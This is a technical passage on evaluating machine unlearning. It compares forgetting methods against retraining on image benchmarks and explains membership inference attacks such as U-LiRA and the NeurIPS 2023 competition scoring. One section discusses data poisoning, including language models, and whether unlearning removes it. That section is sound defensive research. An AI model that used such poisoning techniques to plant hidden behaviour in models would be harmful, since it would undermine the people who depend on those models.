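The proof is for logistic regression with two classes and at least as many weights as examples. It assumes that no example is a linear combination of the others, that training runs to convergence on the whole retain set, and that the strength of weight decay approaches zero. The training labels are probabilities, so the model can fit them exactly with finite scores.

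With two equally likely random labels, the best average prediction for a forgotten example is 50%, which corresponds to a score of 0. The retrained model may give that example a very different score.

For instance, suppose the retained point is (1, 0) and has a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Retraining gives the weights (2, 0), so the forgotten point (1, 1) also gets a score of 2. Random relabelling with fine-tuning keeps the retained point's score at 2 but forces the forgotten point's score to 0. Only the weights (2, −2) produce both scores.

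| Point | Retrained model | Random relabelling with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), retained | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 0.5), new | 88% | 73% |
| (1, 0.9), new | 88% | 55% |
| (1, 1), forgotten | 88% | 50% |

Accuracy on the retain set would not reveal this problem, and average test accuracy might barely change if few test examples are close to the forgotten ones. More fine-tuning cannot help, because the retained point already has the right score. The forgotten examples need a better target than random labels. Dolgova and Stich train a small network on the retained examples most similar to the forget set, then use its predictions on the forget set as the targets.

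Gradient ascent on a forgotten example can increase the error on retained ones. For linear regression, the extra squared error on a retained example is provably, to a first approximation, proportional to the square of its dot product with the forgotten one. In an MNIST experiment that removed the digit 9, the digits whose internal representations were closest to it lost the most accuracy compared with retraining.

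The theorem does not cover plain fine-tuning, which gives the forget set no labels, or SCRUB, which uses a different forget term. But SCRUB also pushes forgotten examples towards outputs that a retrained model might not give, so it seems likely to cause similar errors on nearby inputs.

### Why outputs or weights alone cannot prove forgetting

The network with hidden features constructed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that no score based on a model's outputs can prove forgetting. This includes membership attacks that only query the model and measurements of how far its outputs are from a retrained model's. But the construction is artificial and does not show that ordinary forgetting methods hide information in this way.

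They also prove a limited guarantee about a network's internal activations. At a chosen layer, their method removes the directions in which the activations for forgotten and retained data differ most. A linear classifier using that layer's activations can then explain at most t/(1 + t) of the variation in whether an example is forgotten or retained, where t measures the remaining gap between the two groups' averages. If t is 0.1, the limit is about 9%. The guarantee covers only that layer, and it doesn't strictly apply to the version they use in practice, which adds a small correction for numerical stability.

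Having the full set of weights does not settle the question either because, as Thudi and colleagues pointed out, different data can lead to the same weights. In the two-weight example, retraining on the point (1, 0) with target 1 gives the weights (1, 0), and so does training from zero on the point (2, 0) with target 2. Nobody can tell from those weights which point the model used.

With Gaussian noise, any set of weights could have come from either the forgetting method or the reference procedure. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning therefore applies to a procedure rather than to one finished network. To verify a certificate, an auditor would need evidence that the company ran the stated procedure, with the right data, clipping and amount of noise.

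Tests can still disprove a certificate. If ε is 1 and δ is tiny, no attacker can tell the forgetting method from its reference procedure more than about 73% of the time. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time over many independent runs would show that the proof has an error or that the company did not follow the method.

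## Tests of the model's predictions: forgotten, mislabelled and poisoned examples

Most forgetting methods for deep networks have no certificate, so researchers judge them by testing the networks they produce. The most common test compares the altered network's mistakes with those of a retrained one. Researchers run it on networks small enough to retrain.

Researchers can also test removal methods on training data with wrong labels or tampered pictures. These can affect a network's behaviour in a known way, for example by making it confuse two classes, so researchers can check whether the effect disappears.

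### The first comparison with retraining

Golatkar and colleagues compared Fisher and variational scrubbing with several simpler methods, including plain fine-tuning with a slightly larger learning rate to encourage forgetting, and gradient ascent on the forget set. They also tried random relabelling, which continues training on all the data with random labels for the forget set.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The networks were small All-CNNs pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and each value is an average over three runs.

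| Network | Forget error, 100 pictures removed | Retain error, 100 pictures removed | Test error, 100 pictures removed | Forget error, whole class removed | Retain error, whole class removed | Test error, whole class removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained model | 19.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 21.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
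| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Random relabelling | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 88.1% | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Fisher scrubbing | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% | 100% | 2.6% | 23.7% |
| Variational scrubbing | 6.3% | 8.8% | 20.9% | 100% | 2.3% | 22.8% |

When the forget set was 100 pictures, all three simpler methods left the forget error at zero. Fisher scrubbing brought it within four points of the retrained model's forget error, a gap smaller than the typical variation between retraining runs. But the scrubbed network mislabelled 8% of the retained pictures, and its test error rose from 14.4% to 19.8%, so some of its forget error probably came from general damage to the network.

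After variational scrubbing, the network made fewer mistakes on the forgotten pictures than on the retained ones, so its 6.3% error on the forgotten pictures is not evidence that the noise affected them in particular.

Removing a whole class gave very different results. Gradient ascent matched the retrained model's forget error without harming performance on the retain set. Random relabelling gave a forget error of 88.1%, and 90.2% in the same test on photographs of ten celebrities, both close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten labels. A network trained on random labels learns to pick labels at random, so it still gives the forgotten label about a tenth of the time, whereas a retrained network never does.

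Golatkar and colleagues also measured the networks' confidence by the entropy of their output probabilities. Entropy is zero if one label gets all the probability and about 2.3 nats if all ten labels are equally likely. The retrained network was less confident on the forget set than the original, and both kinds of scrubbing also raised the entropies. After random relabelling, the entropies on the forget set clustered around the level for pure guessing. A retrained network's entropies do not cluster there, so the relabelled pictures stand out, which is called the Streisand effect.

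Fisher scrubbing's close match on 100 pictures did not hold up well in later tests. Kurmanji and colleagues ran the public code on the same kind of forget set. With an All-CNN, the forget error was 13.0%, compared with 25.7% for retraining, and varied greatly between runs. With a ResNet-18, it was 3.0%, compared with 29.7%. Test error still rose by four or five points with both networks. When the forget set was a whole class, Fisher scrubbing reached a forget error of 99% to 100%, but its test error was 26% to 27%, nearly double the retrained model's.

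### Why results for fine-tuning on a whole class vary

When the forget set is a whole class, the correct forget error is 100% or nearly 100%, so differences between experiments are easy to see. The following table shows the error on the forgotten class's training images after plain fine-tuning of the whole network. Kurmanji and colleagues report two sets of runs, which gave slightly different results on CIFAR-10.

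| Study | Network | Pictures | Forget error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurmanji and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% and 0.3% |
| Kurmanji and colleagues | All-CNN | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% and 1.3% |
| Kurmanji and colleagues | Both | Celebrities | 0.0% |
| Golatkar and colleagues | All-CNN | Celebrities | 0.0% |
| Ding and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8.4% |
| Golatkar and colleagues | All-CNN | CIFAR-10 | 10.0% |
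| Ding and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 12.0% |

Goel and colleagues got a much higher figure, 82%, by fine-tuning only the last layer of a different network. Fine-tuning can therefore change most of the predictions for a class or none of them.

The learning rate and the number of passes cannot explain the difference between Kurmanji and colleagues' results and Ding and colleagues' results, because both teams used a learning rate of 0.01 for ten passes. But Kurmanji's team pretrained their networks on similar pictures and did not use data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips pictures during training. Without augmentation, a network sees the same pictures on every pass and can fit them very closely. Kurmanji's team note that their original models had overfitted more than a modern CIFAR model would. A closer fit leaves smaller gradients, so fine-tuning changes the network less.

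The larger learning rate probably helps explain why Golatkar and colleagues saw more forgetting on CIFAR-10, although they also used pretraining. The same method had no effect on the celebrity photographs. That collection has only about 5,000 training pictures, so the same number of passes gives far fewer training steps than on CIFAR-10.

A summary table by Ding and colleagues has the headings for retain accuracy and the result of a membership attack switched, so fine-tuning appears to have reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 40.8%. Their full results give this accuracy as 99.9%.

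Results also depend on whether a study scores training or test pictures. In one set of runs by Kurmanji and colleagues, fine-tuning a ResNet-18 changed the predictions for only 0.3% of the forgotten class's training pictures, but test error fell from 16.3% to 15.1%, about three-quarters of the way to the retrained model's 14.7%. This test error must exclude the forgotten class, because a retrained model gets every picture of that class wrong and could hardly score 14.7% if they were counted. The All-CNN showed the same pattern, but fine-tuning to forget only 100 pictures brought no such improvement in test error.

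The likely reason is that the forgotten class was dogs, and the original network had misclassified some unseen cats and other animals as dogs. Fine-tuning slightly lowers the score for "dog" on every picture. That is enough to correct some errors where the scores were close, but not to change the answer for a training picture of a dog, which the network classifies with very high confidence. Measuring forgetting on unseen dogs would therefore probably show more of it than measuring it on the training pictures. The effect is not reliable, though, since the test error fell by less than 0.2 points in the other set of runs.

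### A benchmark of 18 methods

Fine-tuning looks much better in the largest comparison, *Deep Unlearn*, in which Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested 18 forgetting methods on nine combinations of network and dataset. They used ResNet-18 and TinyViT, a small image transformer, with datasets of digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. The forget set was always a random 10% of the training data, and they applied each method to ten original models with different starting weights.

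Their main measure divides a network's accuracy by the retrained model's on each of the retain, forget and test sets, then adds up how far the three ratios are from 1. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the original model's ratios were 0.98, 1.81 and 1.02, which gives a deviation of 0.02 + 0.81 + 0.02, or 0.85. Nearly all of it comes from the forget set, where the original model was 98% accurate and the retrained model 55%. Fine-tuning reduced the deviation to 0.05 and SCRUB to 0.15.

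For each of the nine combinations, Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups. They then ranked the methods mainly by how often each was in the best group. They made a second ranking the same way, based on how well each method resisted a simple membership attack.

| Method | Times in best group, accuracy | Rank, accuracy | Times in best group, attack | Rank, attack |
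|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 8 of 9 | Joint 1st | 6 of 9 | Joint 3rd |
| Random relabelling | 5 of 9 | Joint 5th | 6 of 9 | 4th |
| SCRUB | 4 of 9 | 6th | 5 of 9 | 6th |
| Fisher scrubbing | 0 of 9 | 12th (last) | 0 of 9 | 12th (last) |

The ranks make SCRUB look better than it was, because tied methods share a rank and no rank is skipped after a tie. Ten methods finished ahead of SCRUB on accuracy and eleven on resistance to the attack. Fisher scrubbing failed to produce ten usable models for any of the nine combinations. This is a harsh test for Fisher scrubbing, because its theory assumes a small forget set and retrained weights close to the original ones.

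Fine-tuning's high rank seems to contradict the results of Ding and colleagues, who also removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. Their fine-tuned network had a forget error of 0.2%, compared with 5.8% for the retrained network. In the benchmark, the fine-tuned network had a forget error of 16%, slightly above the retrained network's 13%.

The difference probably comes from how Cadet and colleagues chose the settings. They ran 300 trials per method to find settings that brought the accuracies close to the retrained model's while resisting the membership attack. Aggressive enough fine-tuning disrupts the original fit, and the network then relearns the retain set. Once the individual pictures are no longer memorized, accuracy on a random forget set should fall to about the test accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the fine-tuned network scored 84% on the forget set and 82% on the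 test set. But its test accuracy was three points lower than the original network's and five points lower than the retrained model's.

This search needs a retrained model as a target, and a company that already had one would not need a forgetting method. The search is also slow. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with the chosen settings took about an eighth as long as retraining, so 300 runs of that length would take about 37 times as long as retraining. The benchmark therefore shows that good fine-tuning settings exist when the forget set is random, but not that someone could find them without retraining.

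The rankings also give large and small differences equal weight. With ResNet-18, the worst method's deviation was 1.61 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.09 on the clothing pictures, yet a method gains as much from being in the best group on one as on the other.

### When doing nothing also matches retraining

On MNIST's handwritten digits, the original model in the benchmark had a deviation of 0.01 before any attempt at forgetting. Most digits are ordinary examples that a network can classify correctly without having trained on them, so any method that does not change the network will pass this test.

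The same thing happened when Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 photographs of one celebrity. The retrained ResNet-18 mislabelled 1.0% of them, compared with 0% for the original model and 4.7% for the SCRUB model. By this measure, the original model was closer to the retrained one than the SCRUB model was.

Averages over several measures can also hide a failure to forget. Ding and colleagues average the gaps to the retrained model over four measures. When they used plain fine-tuning to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the average gap was only 4.5 points. That average includes gaps below 0.1 points in retain and test accuracy, but an original model that already did well on both would also have had small gaps. Error on the forget set had moved only about 3% of the way from zero to the retrained model's value.

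The original model should therefore appear in every comparison. If it's already close to the retrained model, the test has little power to distinguish a good forgetting method from one that does nothing.

*Challenging Forgets* shows how much the choice of forget set matters. Instead of drawing examples at random, it searches for a "worst-case" forget set of a chosen size. Each training example i gets a number wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if it is not. The search minimises

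Σ wᵢ × (loss on example i after forgetting) + γ × Σ wᵢ²

where γ sets the strength of the second term, which penalises large values of w. The losses depend on the choice of forget set too, because every choice leads to a different network after forgetting. The search therefore has an inner problem, in which the network trains to lower its loss on the retained examples and raise it on the chosen ones. The outer problem then looks for the examples on which the loss stays lowest despite this. These are the ones the network finds hardest to get wrong.

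The paper tested retraining and the sparse version of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with forget sets of several sizes. For both methods, the forget error was lower on the worst-case sets than on random ones. The results for random sets also varied more, so a comparison based on one random draw could favour a method by luck. Removing the worst-case sets did not reduce the retrained model's accuracy on the remaining data or the test set, so the network must have learned much the same things from the other pictures.

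Random forget sets are a hard test if the goal is to make the network fail on the forgotten examples, but they can be a very easy one if the goal is to match a retrained model. If the original and retrained models both label every picture in the set correctly, leaving the original unchanged gives a perfect score. A better test of whether a method matches retraining would use examples on which the two models disagree most, such as unusual pictures that the original had to memorise. Finding these examples normally requires some retraining, which may be one reason why random forget sets are so common.

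### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels can provide a more demanding test, because they change what the original model does on new pictures. Kurmanji and colleagues took 100 training pictures from each of the first five classes of CIFAR-10. They labelled 50 of the aeroplanes as cars and 50 of the cars as aeroplanes, then trained the original model on the resulting dataset. The forget set was these 100 mislabelled pictures.

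They then counted how many test pictures of aeroplanes the network labelled as cars, and the reverse. There were 100 test pictures of each class, so the highest possible count is 200. The published figures are average counts over three runs, not percentages. The original ResNet averaged 92.0, or 46%, which is close to guessing, as expected when half the labels in each class were wrong.

The next table gives the counts for this test and for similar ones with more pictures or with celebrity photographs. A dash means the paper gives no result.

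| Pictures and network | Highest possible count | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Fisher scrubbing | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 5 classes, ResNet | 200 | 92.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR, 5 classes, All-CNN | 200 | 80.7 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 18.0 | 11.3 |
| Celebrities, 5 classes, ResNet | 200 | 108.0 | 63.7 | 109.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Celebrities, 5 classes, All-CNN | 200 | 105.7 | 39.7 | 88.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
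| CIFAR, 10 classes, ResNet | 2,000 | 356.0 | 255.0 | – | 30.3 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR, 10 classes, All-CNN | 2,000 | 348.7 | 223.7 | – | 54.0 | 23.7 |
| Celebrities, 10 classes, ResNet | 200 | 46.0 | 15.7 | – | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Celebrities, 10 classes, All-CNN | 200 | 56.3 | 9.0 | – | 0.3 | 0.0 |

SCRUB removed most of the confusion in every test, and in several it was as good as retraining. Fisher scrubbing barely helped, as expected, because adding noise around the original weights can't correct a network's confusion between aeroplanes and cars. The tangent-kernel version of scrubbing, which shifts the weights, did better, with a count of 52.0 for the five-class ResNet.

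Plain fine-tuning was more uneven, removing only 14% of the confusion in the first test but 84% in the last. Differences between the original models may explain part of this gap. The five-class CIFAR ResNet had fitted every training label, right or wrong, so fine-tuning on the correct labels had little left to improve. In the ten-class celebrity tests, the original models still mislabelled 1.2% of the retained pictures and had not fitted roughly 16% of the wrong labels, so they could still learn from the correctly labelled pictures.

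SCRUB also had an advantage in tuning. Kurmanji and colleagues adjusted its batch sizes and numbers of passes for each dataset and network, whereas fine-tuning always ran for ten passes at the same learning rate. The gap might be smaller with better settings, since fine-tuning did well in the benchmark after extensive tuning. Better settings might also narrow the gap between SCRUB and NegGrad+, which had a count of 69.0 in the first test. After NegGrad+, the network rejected the wrong label for only about 13% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with 96% after SCRUB. The two methods push forgotten examples in similar directions, so NegGrad+'s weaker push may explain much of the difference.

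The count also ignores every mistake that involves a third class. A method called Bad Teacher trains a copy of the original model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set. Its count in the first test was only 27.0, which looks close to retraining. But much of the confusion between aeroplanes and cars had turned into other errors, and the network mislabelled 47% of the images in those two classes, about twice the retrained model's 24%.

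SCRUB's overall error on these two classes was 19%, lower than the retrained model's. With only three runs, this could be chance, but SCRUB may also have benefited from using more pictures. The retrained model learns only from the 50 correctly labelled pictures in each class, whereas SCRUB also uses the 50 mislabelled ones, training the model away from the original model's wrong answers. Once the model has learned not to call an aeroplane a car, the correctly labelled pictures may be enough to indicate the right class. SCRUB might therefore repair the classifier partly by using information from the forget set. This would help correct mistakes, but it would not count as removing the influence of those pictures.

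### Poisoned examples

Data poisoning means altering training examples so that the network learns something harmful. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024, revised in 2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether forgetting methods can undo the harm once someone has identified the poisoned examples and put them in the forget set. They used three kinds of poisoning:

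- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's accuracy in general.
- Targeted poisoning makes the model give the wrong answer for particular test examples.
- Gaussian poisoning, which they introduced for this study, adds random noise to some training examples and leaves their labels alone. It is meant to leave a measurable trace rather than do harm.

To detect Gaussian poisoning, they compute how the loss on a clean version of a poisoned picture would change with each pixel. They then take the dot product of this gradient with the noise they had added to the picture. If the network never trained on the noise, the gradient and the noise are unrelated, and the dot products average zero over many pictures. If it did, the loss tends to respond to the noise pattern, and the average moves away from zero. A successful forgetting method should return the average to zero.

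Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning methods, including fine-tuning on the retain set and SCRUB, on image classifiers and language models. They found that the methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning across different attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and concluded that the methods currently offer little benefit over retraining.

SCRUB does much worse here than in the label-swap test, which may be because the harm is in a different place. In the label-swap test, the harm is in the original model's answers on the forget set, so training a copy to disagree with those answers targets it directly. In Gaussian poisoning, the labels are correct, but the network has learned a faint pattern in the pixels. Training it to stop labelling a frog as a frog does not train it to ignore that pattern. Fine-tuning has a different weakness here. As in the two-weight example,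 clean pictures may give little or no gradient against a change that only the poisoned pictures caused.

SCRUB's success on swapped labels is therefore good evidence that it can repair that kind of mistake, but poor evidence that it removes the influence of bad data in general.

### What the predictions leave open

Two networks can have the same error rate and still make different mistakes. Suppose a retrained model and a fine-tuned one each mislabel 20 of 100 forgotten pictures. They might get the same 20 wrong, or they might share no mistakes, in which case one model is right and the other wrong on 40 pictures. Most of the error rates in these studies would not show this difference, but it would appear in a picture-by-picture comparison with several retrained models.

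Tests for a known mark avoid some of this uncertainty, but they can detect only the mark the researchers planted. A network that no longer confuses aeroplanes with cars could still have memorised details of the mislabelled pictures. When someone asks a company to delete ordinary personal data, there is usually no planted mark to look for.

Similar predictions do not imply similar weights either. Cadet and colleagues measured the distance between each network's weights and those of the retrained model. No method came consistently close, and networks with very different accuracies were often about equally far away. Distance is a crude measure, since retrained models can also be far apart from each other. Still, even the methods that best reproduced the retrained model's accuracies did not recover its weights.

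## Membership inference: can an observer tell what was forgotten?

In the confidence plots of Golatkar and colleagues, the forgotten pictures stood out more after random relabelling than before, an example of the Streisand effect. Membership inference quantifies this kind of comparison. An attacker sees a model's output on an example and guesses whether the example was in the training data. To test forgetting, researchers give the attacker a mix of forgotten examples and examples never used in training, and measure how well the attacker tells them apart.

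### Why 50% is the ideal score

If half the examples in the mixture are forgotten and half are unseen, random guessing is right 50% of the time. A retrained model never trained on either half, so an attack on it should also score about 50%. A higher score on another network means that its outputs differ between forgotten and unseen examples. The network may still perform better on the forgotten examples than on the unseen ones, or it may now perform worse on them.

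The forgotten and unseen examples have to be of the same kinds. If the forget set held only dogs and the unseen set held every class, an attacker could do well just by recognising dogs. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore took the unseen pictures from the forgotten class. The test also needs enough examples. With 100 in each set, chance typically shifts the score by three or four points. When the same team removed only 10 pictures from a CIFAR-100 network, the attack's score on the retrained model averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs.

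*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a different scoring rule, used by Jia and colleagues. The attacker learns to separate retained pictures from test pictures, and the score is the number of forgotten pictures it classes as unseen. A network that was abnormally unsure of every forgotten picture could score very well, even though those pictures would be easy to spot.

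### One rule for every picture

The simple attack of Kurmanji and colleagues uses only the network's loss on each picture. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the losses of some forgotten and unseen pictures and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Forget error, 100 pictures removed | Attack accuracy, 100 pictures removed | Forget error, whole class removed | Attack accuracy, whole class removed |
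|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% |
| Retrained model | 29.3% | 54.0% | 100% | 49.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0% | 64.0% | 0.3% | 75.6% |
| SCRUB | 71.7% | 78.0% | 100% | 52.2% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.3% | 58.7% | 100% | 52.2% |

Plain fine-tuning gave little or no protection. The network still fitted the forgotten pictures almost perfectly, so their losses were near zero, while the losses for many unseen pictures were higher.

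When a whole class was removed, fine-tuning made the attack more accurate than it was on the original model. The likely reason is again that fine-tuning slightly lowers every picture's "dog" score, which raises the loss more for unseen dogs than for the training dogs.

SCRUB had the opposite problem when the forget set was 100 pictures, raising the forget error to more than twice the retrained model's. The retain set contained thousands of other dogs, so the network could presumably recognise many unseen ones, and an unusually high loss marked a picture as forgotten. The attack was more accurate than on the original model, so SCRUB had made these pictures more exposed.

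When the whole dog class is removed, a network that has forgotten it classifies no image as a dog. Forgotten and unseen dogs then both have high losses, so SCRUB cannot make them distinguishable by raising the loss on forgotten dogs too far. Class forgetting is therefore an easy test for SCRUB here too, and SCRUB's 52.2% result is weak evidence of how well it would protect one person's pictures.

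Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint removed most of the damage in the 100-picture test. But the forget error after rewinding had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the three runs, so the choice of checkpoint was not very reliable.

### A separate rule for each picture

The simple attack is weak because it applies one cut-off to every picture. Suppose networks that never trained on a picture of an odd-looking aeroplane give the correct label a probability of about 0.2, and networks that have supposedly forgotten it give 0.6. An attacker with a single cut-off might class the picture as unseen, because many ordinary unseen pictures get 0.9 or more. An attacker who knows how networks that never trained on this picture usually respond to it would see that 0.6 is too high.

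Carlini and colleagues built such an attack for ordinary membership inference and called it LiRA, for Likelihood Ratio Attack. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted it to forgetting, and Hayes and colleagues developed a version called U-LiRA. It works as follows for a single picture:

1. Train many networks of the attacker's own, called shadow models, on random samples of the data. Some samples include the picture and others don't.
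2. Apply the forgetting method to shadow models that trained on the picture, with the picture in the forget set.
3. Record the probability p that each shadow model gives the correct label, and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)). This makes the values closer to a bell curve.
4. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that forgot the picture and another to those from models that never trained on it.
5. Compute the same value for the network under attack and see which curve is higher at that point.

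For example, suppose the "forgotten" curve has an average of 2, the "unseen" curve has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The network under attack gives the correct label a probability of 0.82, which converts to 1.5. The "forgotten" curve is about 2.7 times as high there, so the attacker puts the chance that the network forgot the picture at 73%. Over many networks, this attacker would be right 84% of the time. If the forgetting method worked perfectly, the curves would coincide and the attacker would be right only 50% of the time.

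This attack assumes that the attacker knows the training procedure and the forgetting method, and has data similar to the training set. Hayes and colleagues defend these strong assumptions by arguing that privacy concerns the worst case, so an evaluation should approximate the best possible attacker as closely as it can.

### How much the simple attack missed

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They applied each forgetting method to every network 40 times, removing a different set of 200 dog pictures each time. This gave 10,240 networks per method, half of which served as shadow models and half as targets. For each dog picture, the attacker had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never trained on it.

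Without any forgetting, the simple attack and U-LiRA were both over 78% accurate. Against the two best methods, SCRUB and fine-tuning with the L1 penalty, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%. Someone who ran only that test would conclude that the pictures were nearly safe from detection. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing, which is 50% accurate, was two to three times as large as the simple attack's. For example, if the simple attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%.

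The simple attack did worse even though it had the advantage of training on labelled outputs from the network under attack. But both attacks ranked the forgetting methods in a similar order. A simple attack may therefore be good enough to choose between two methods, but it should not be used to decide whether either one is safe.

These averages hide large differences between pictures. CF-k, which here meant fine-tuning only the last block of layers, hardly changed the exposure of most forgotten pictures. SCRUB and the L1 version reduced it for many more. But every method made some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before, so a person who asked for deletion could end up worse off and have no way of knowing.

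An audit's result also depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues used SCRUB to make 100 networks forget the same picture. The networks differed only in the random order of their training batches. U-LiRA usually identified the picture with high confidence, but it was wrong about ten of the networks, so an audit of only one network could easily have been wrong.

### Why stopping at the right moment is hard

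Because U-LiRA judges every example separately, it exposes the missing targets problem: no single checkpoint suits the whole forget set.

Hayes and colleagues measured how the accuracy of U-LiRA, a membership inference attack, changed as PaLM 2, a Google language model, was made to forget training examples. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 examples of their own, including 100 strings of random characters and 100 answers containing invented private information. They then made it forget one group at a time. For the random strings, the attack was least accurate after two passes. As forgetting continued, the model assigned the strings lower probabilities than a model that had never seen them would, and the attack became more accurate again. For the private information, leakage fell slowly, and the attack was still nearly 80% accurate after ten passes.

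They also tried to stop forgetting each random string as soon as its probability had dropped to the average for models that had never trained on it. This did not work well, because forgetting the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of those already set aside. The attack was still more than 75% accurate at the end.

### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

A public competition at NeurIPS in 2023 used the same per-example idea to rank forgetting methods. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that nearly 1,200 teams took part. The network was a ResNet-18 that predicted age group from photographs of faces. The forget set was about 2% of the training photographs, with each person's photographs either all in it or all out of it. Entrants could not see the data, and each method had to run within about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

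The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the resulting networks with 512 retrained ones, one forgotten picture at a time. They tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart by their confidence in the correct label. Some rules used a single cut-off, while others picked out values between two cut-offs, since some forgetting methods produce outputs that cluster more tightly than retrained networks' do.

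Each rule makes two kinds of error, and their rates together give an estimate of ε, which a certificate would limit. If a rule misclassifies 10% of one group and 20% of the other, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1, ignoring δ. The organisers kept the highest estimate for each picture, which comes from the strongest attack. A picture's points halved with each increase of 0.5 in ε, so a picture at 2.1 received an eighth of the points of one at 0.6. The final score was the average points per picture in the forget set, multiplied by the network's accuracy on the retain set and its accuracy on the test set, each divided by the retrained model's accuracy on the same set.

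Plain fine-tuning, which the organisers supplied as the baseline, had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods they later analysed. The fine-tuned model was 93.6% accurate on the forget set, compared with 85.6% for the retrained model. SCRUB kept its accuracy on retained and test pictures but also scored poorly on forgetting, and several of the leading entries beat it even though the organisers had tuned it directly on the competition score.

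Most of the entries first damaged the network and then repaired it. Some reset layers to random values, others added random noise to the weights, and one reset the 99% of weights that were smallest in magnitude. Nearly all then trained on the retain set, often while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. Damaging the weights restores the gradient that plain fine-tuning lacks. The entries resemble EU-k and certified noisy fine-tuning, but they come without a proof.

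The entry that reset 99% of the weights forgot best but lost the most points for accuracy. The leading entries also had an advantage over SCRUB because they had been developed against this score. When Triantafillou and colleagues moved the methods to pictures of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the leading entries still beat the older methods, and the team found no settings that worked for one entry.

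Comparing a method's accuracy on the forget set with the retrained model's takes less compute than calculating the forgetting score, but it could not replace that score. Methods with similar accuracy gaps often had very different forgetting scores, so prediction tests that report only average error are a poor measure of how identifiable each picture is.

### What happens to the data that stay

Forgetting can also reduce the privacy of people who did not ask for deletion. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on the retained dog images before and after forgetting. With SCRUB and L1 fine-tuning, over half of the images became easier to identify as training data, and with NegGrad+ nearly 70% did. All these methods train further on the retain set, so the network may memorise more of it. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy for this extra training.

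*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a simpler attack. On CIFAR-100, the share of retained pictures that the attack correctly identified as training data rose from 81% to 87% after SCRUB and from 83% to 91% after the sparsity method. It also rose after full retraining, from 82% to over 90%, so extra training on the retain set cannot be the only cause. Another possible cause is what earlier work calls the privacy onion effect, in which removing the most exposed examples leaves others more exposed.

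This evidence is weaker than that of Hayes and colleagues because the percentages count only retained pictures, so an attack that labeled every picture as training data would score 100%. Some of the rise could come from an attack that labels more pictures as training data, including ones the network never saw.

### Attackers who saw the network before and after

In the main attack of Fu and colleagues, the attacker has access to the network from both before and after forgetting. A customer of an online service might have this access if the company updated its model after a deletion. The attacker compares the probability that each version assigns to the correct label. A forgotten picture might go from 0.99 to 0.6, while a retained one stays near 0.99 and an unseen one stays near 0.6. A small classifier, trained on the attacker's own pair of shadow models, sorts pictures into these three groups.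 If the groups are the same size, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table shows the attack's overall accuracy on ResNet-18 networks. CINIC-10 has ten classes of small pictures, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Forgetting method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 80.0% | 59.3% | 92.5% |
| Sparsity | 80.0% | 62.9% | 92.8% |
| SCRUB | 73.6% | 57.0% | 89.3% |

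The attack works against full retraining, which leaves nothing of the forget set in the new weights. The change between the versions exposes the picture, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found with exact deletion. A high score on this attack is a privacy problem for the person who asked for deletion, but it isn't evidence that the forgetting method failed.

Fu and colleagues attribute the attack's lower accuracy against approximate methods to incomplete forgetting, which leaves some forgotten pictures looking like retained ones. A company that ignored the request and kept the original network would give the attacker no change to detect. A low score can therefore be a sign of poor forgetting, so the attack cannot rank forgetting methods. Fu and colleagues did not test plain fine-tuning. Of the three defences they tried, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, gave the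 best balance between privacy and accuracy.

### What success and failure prove

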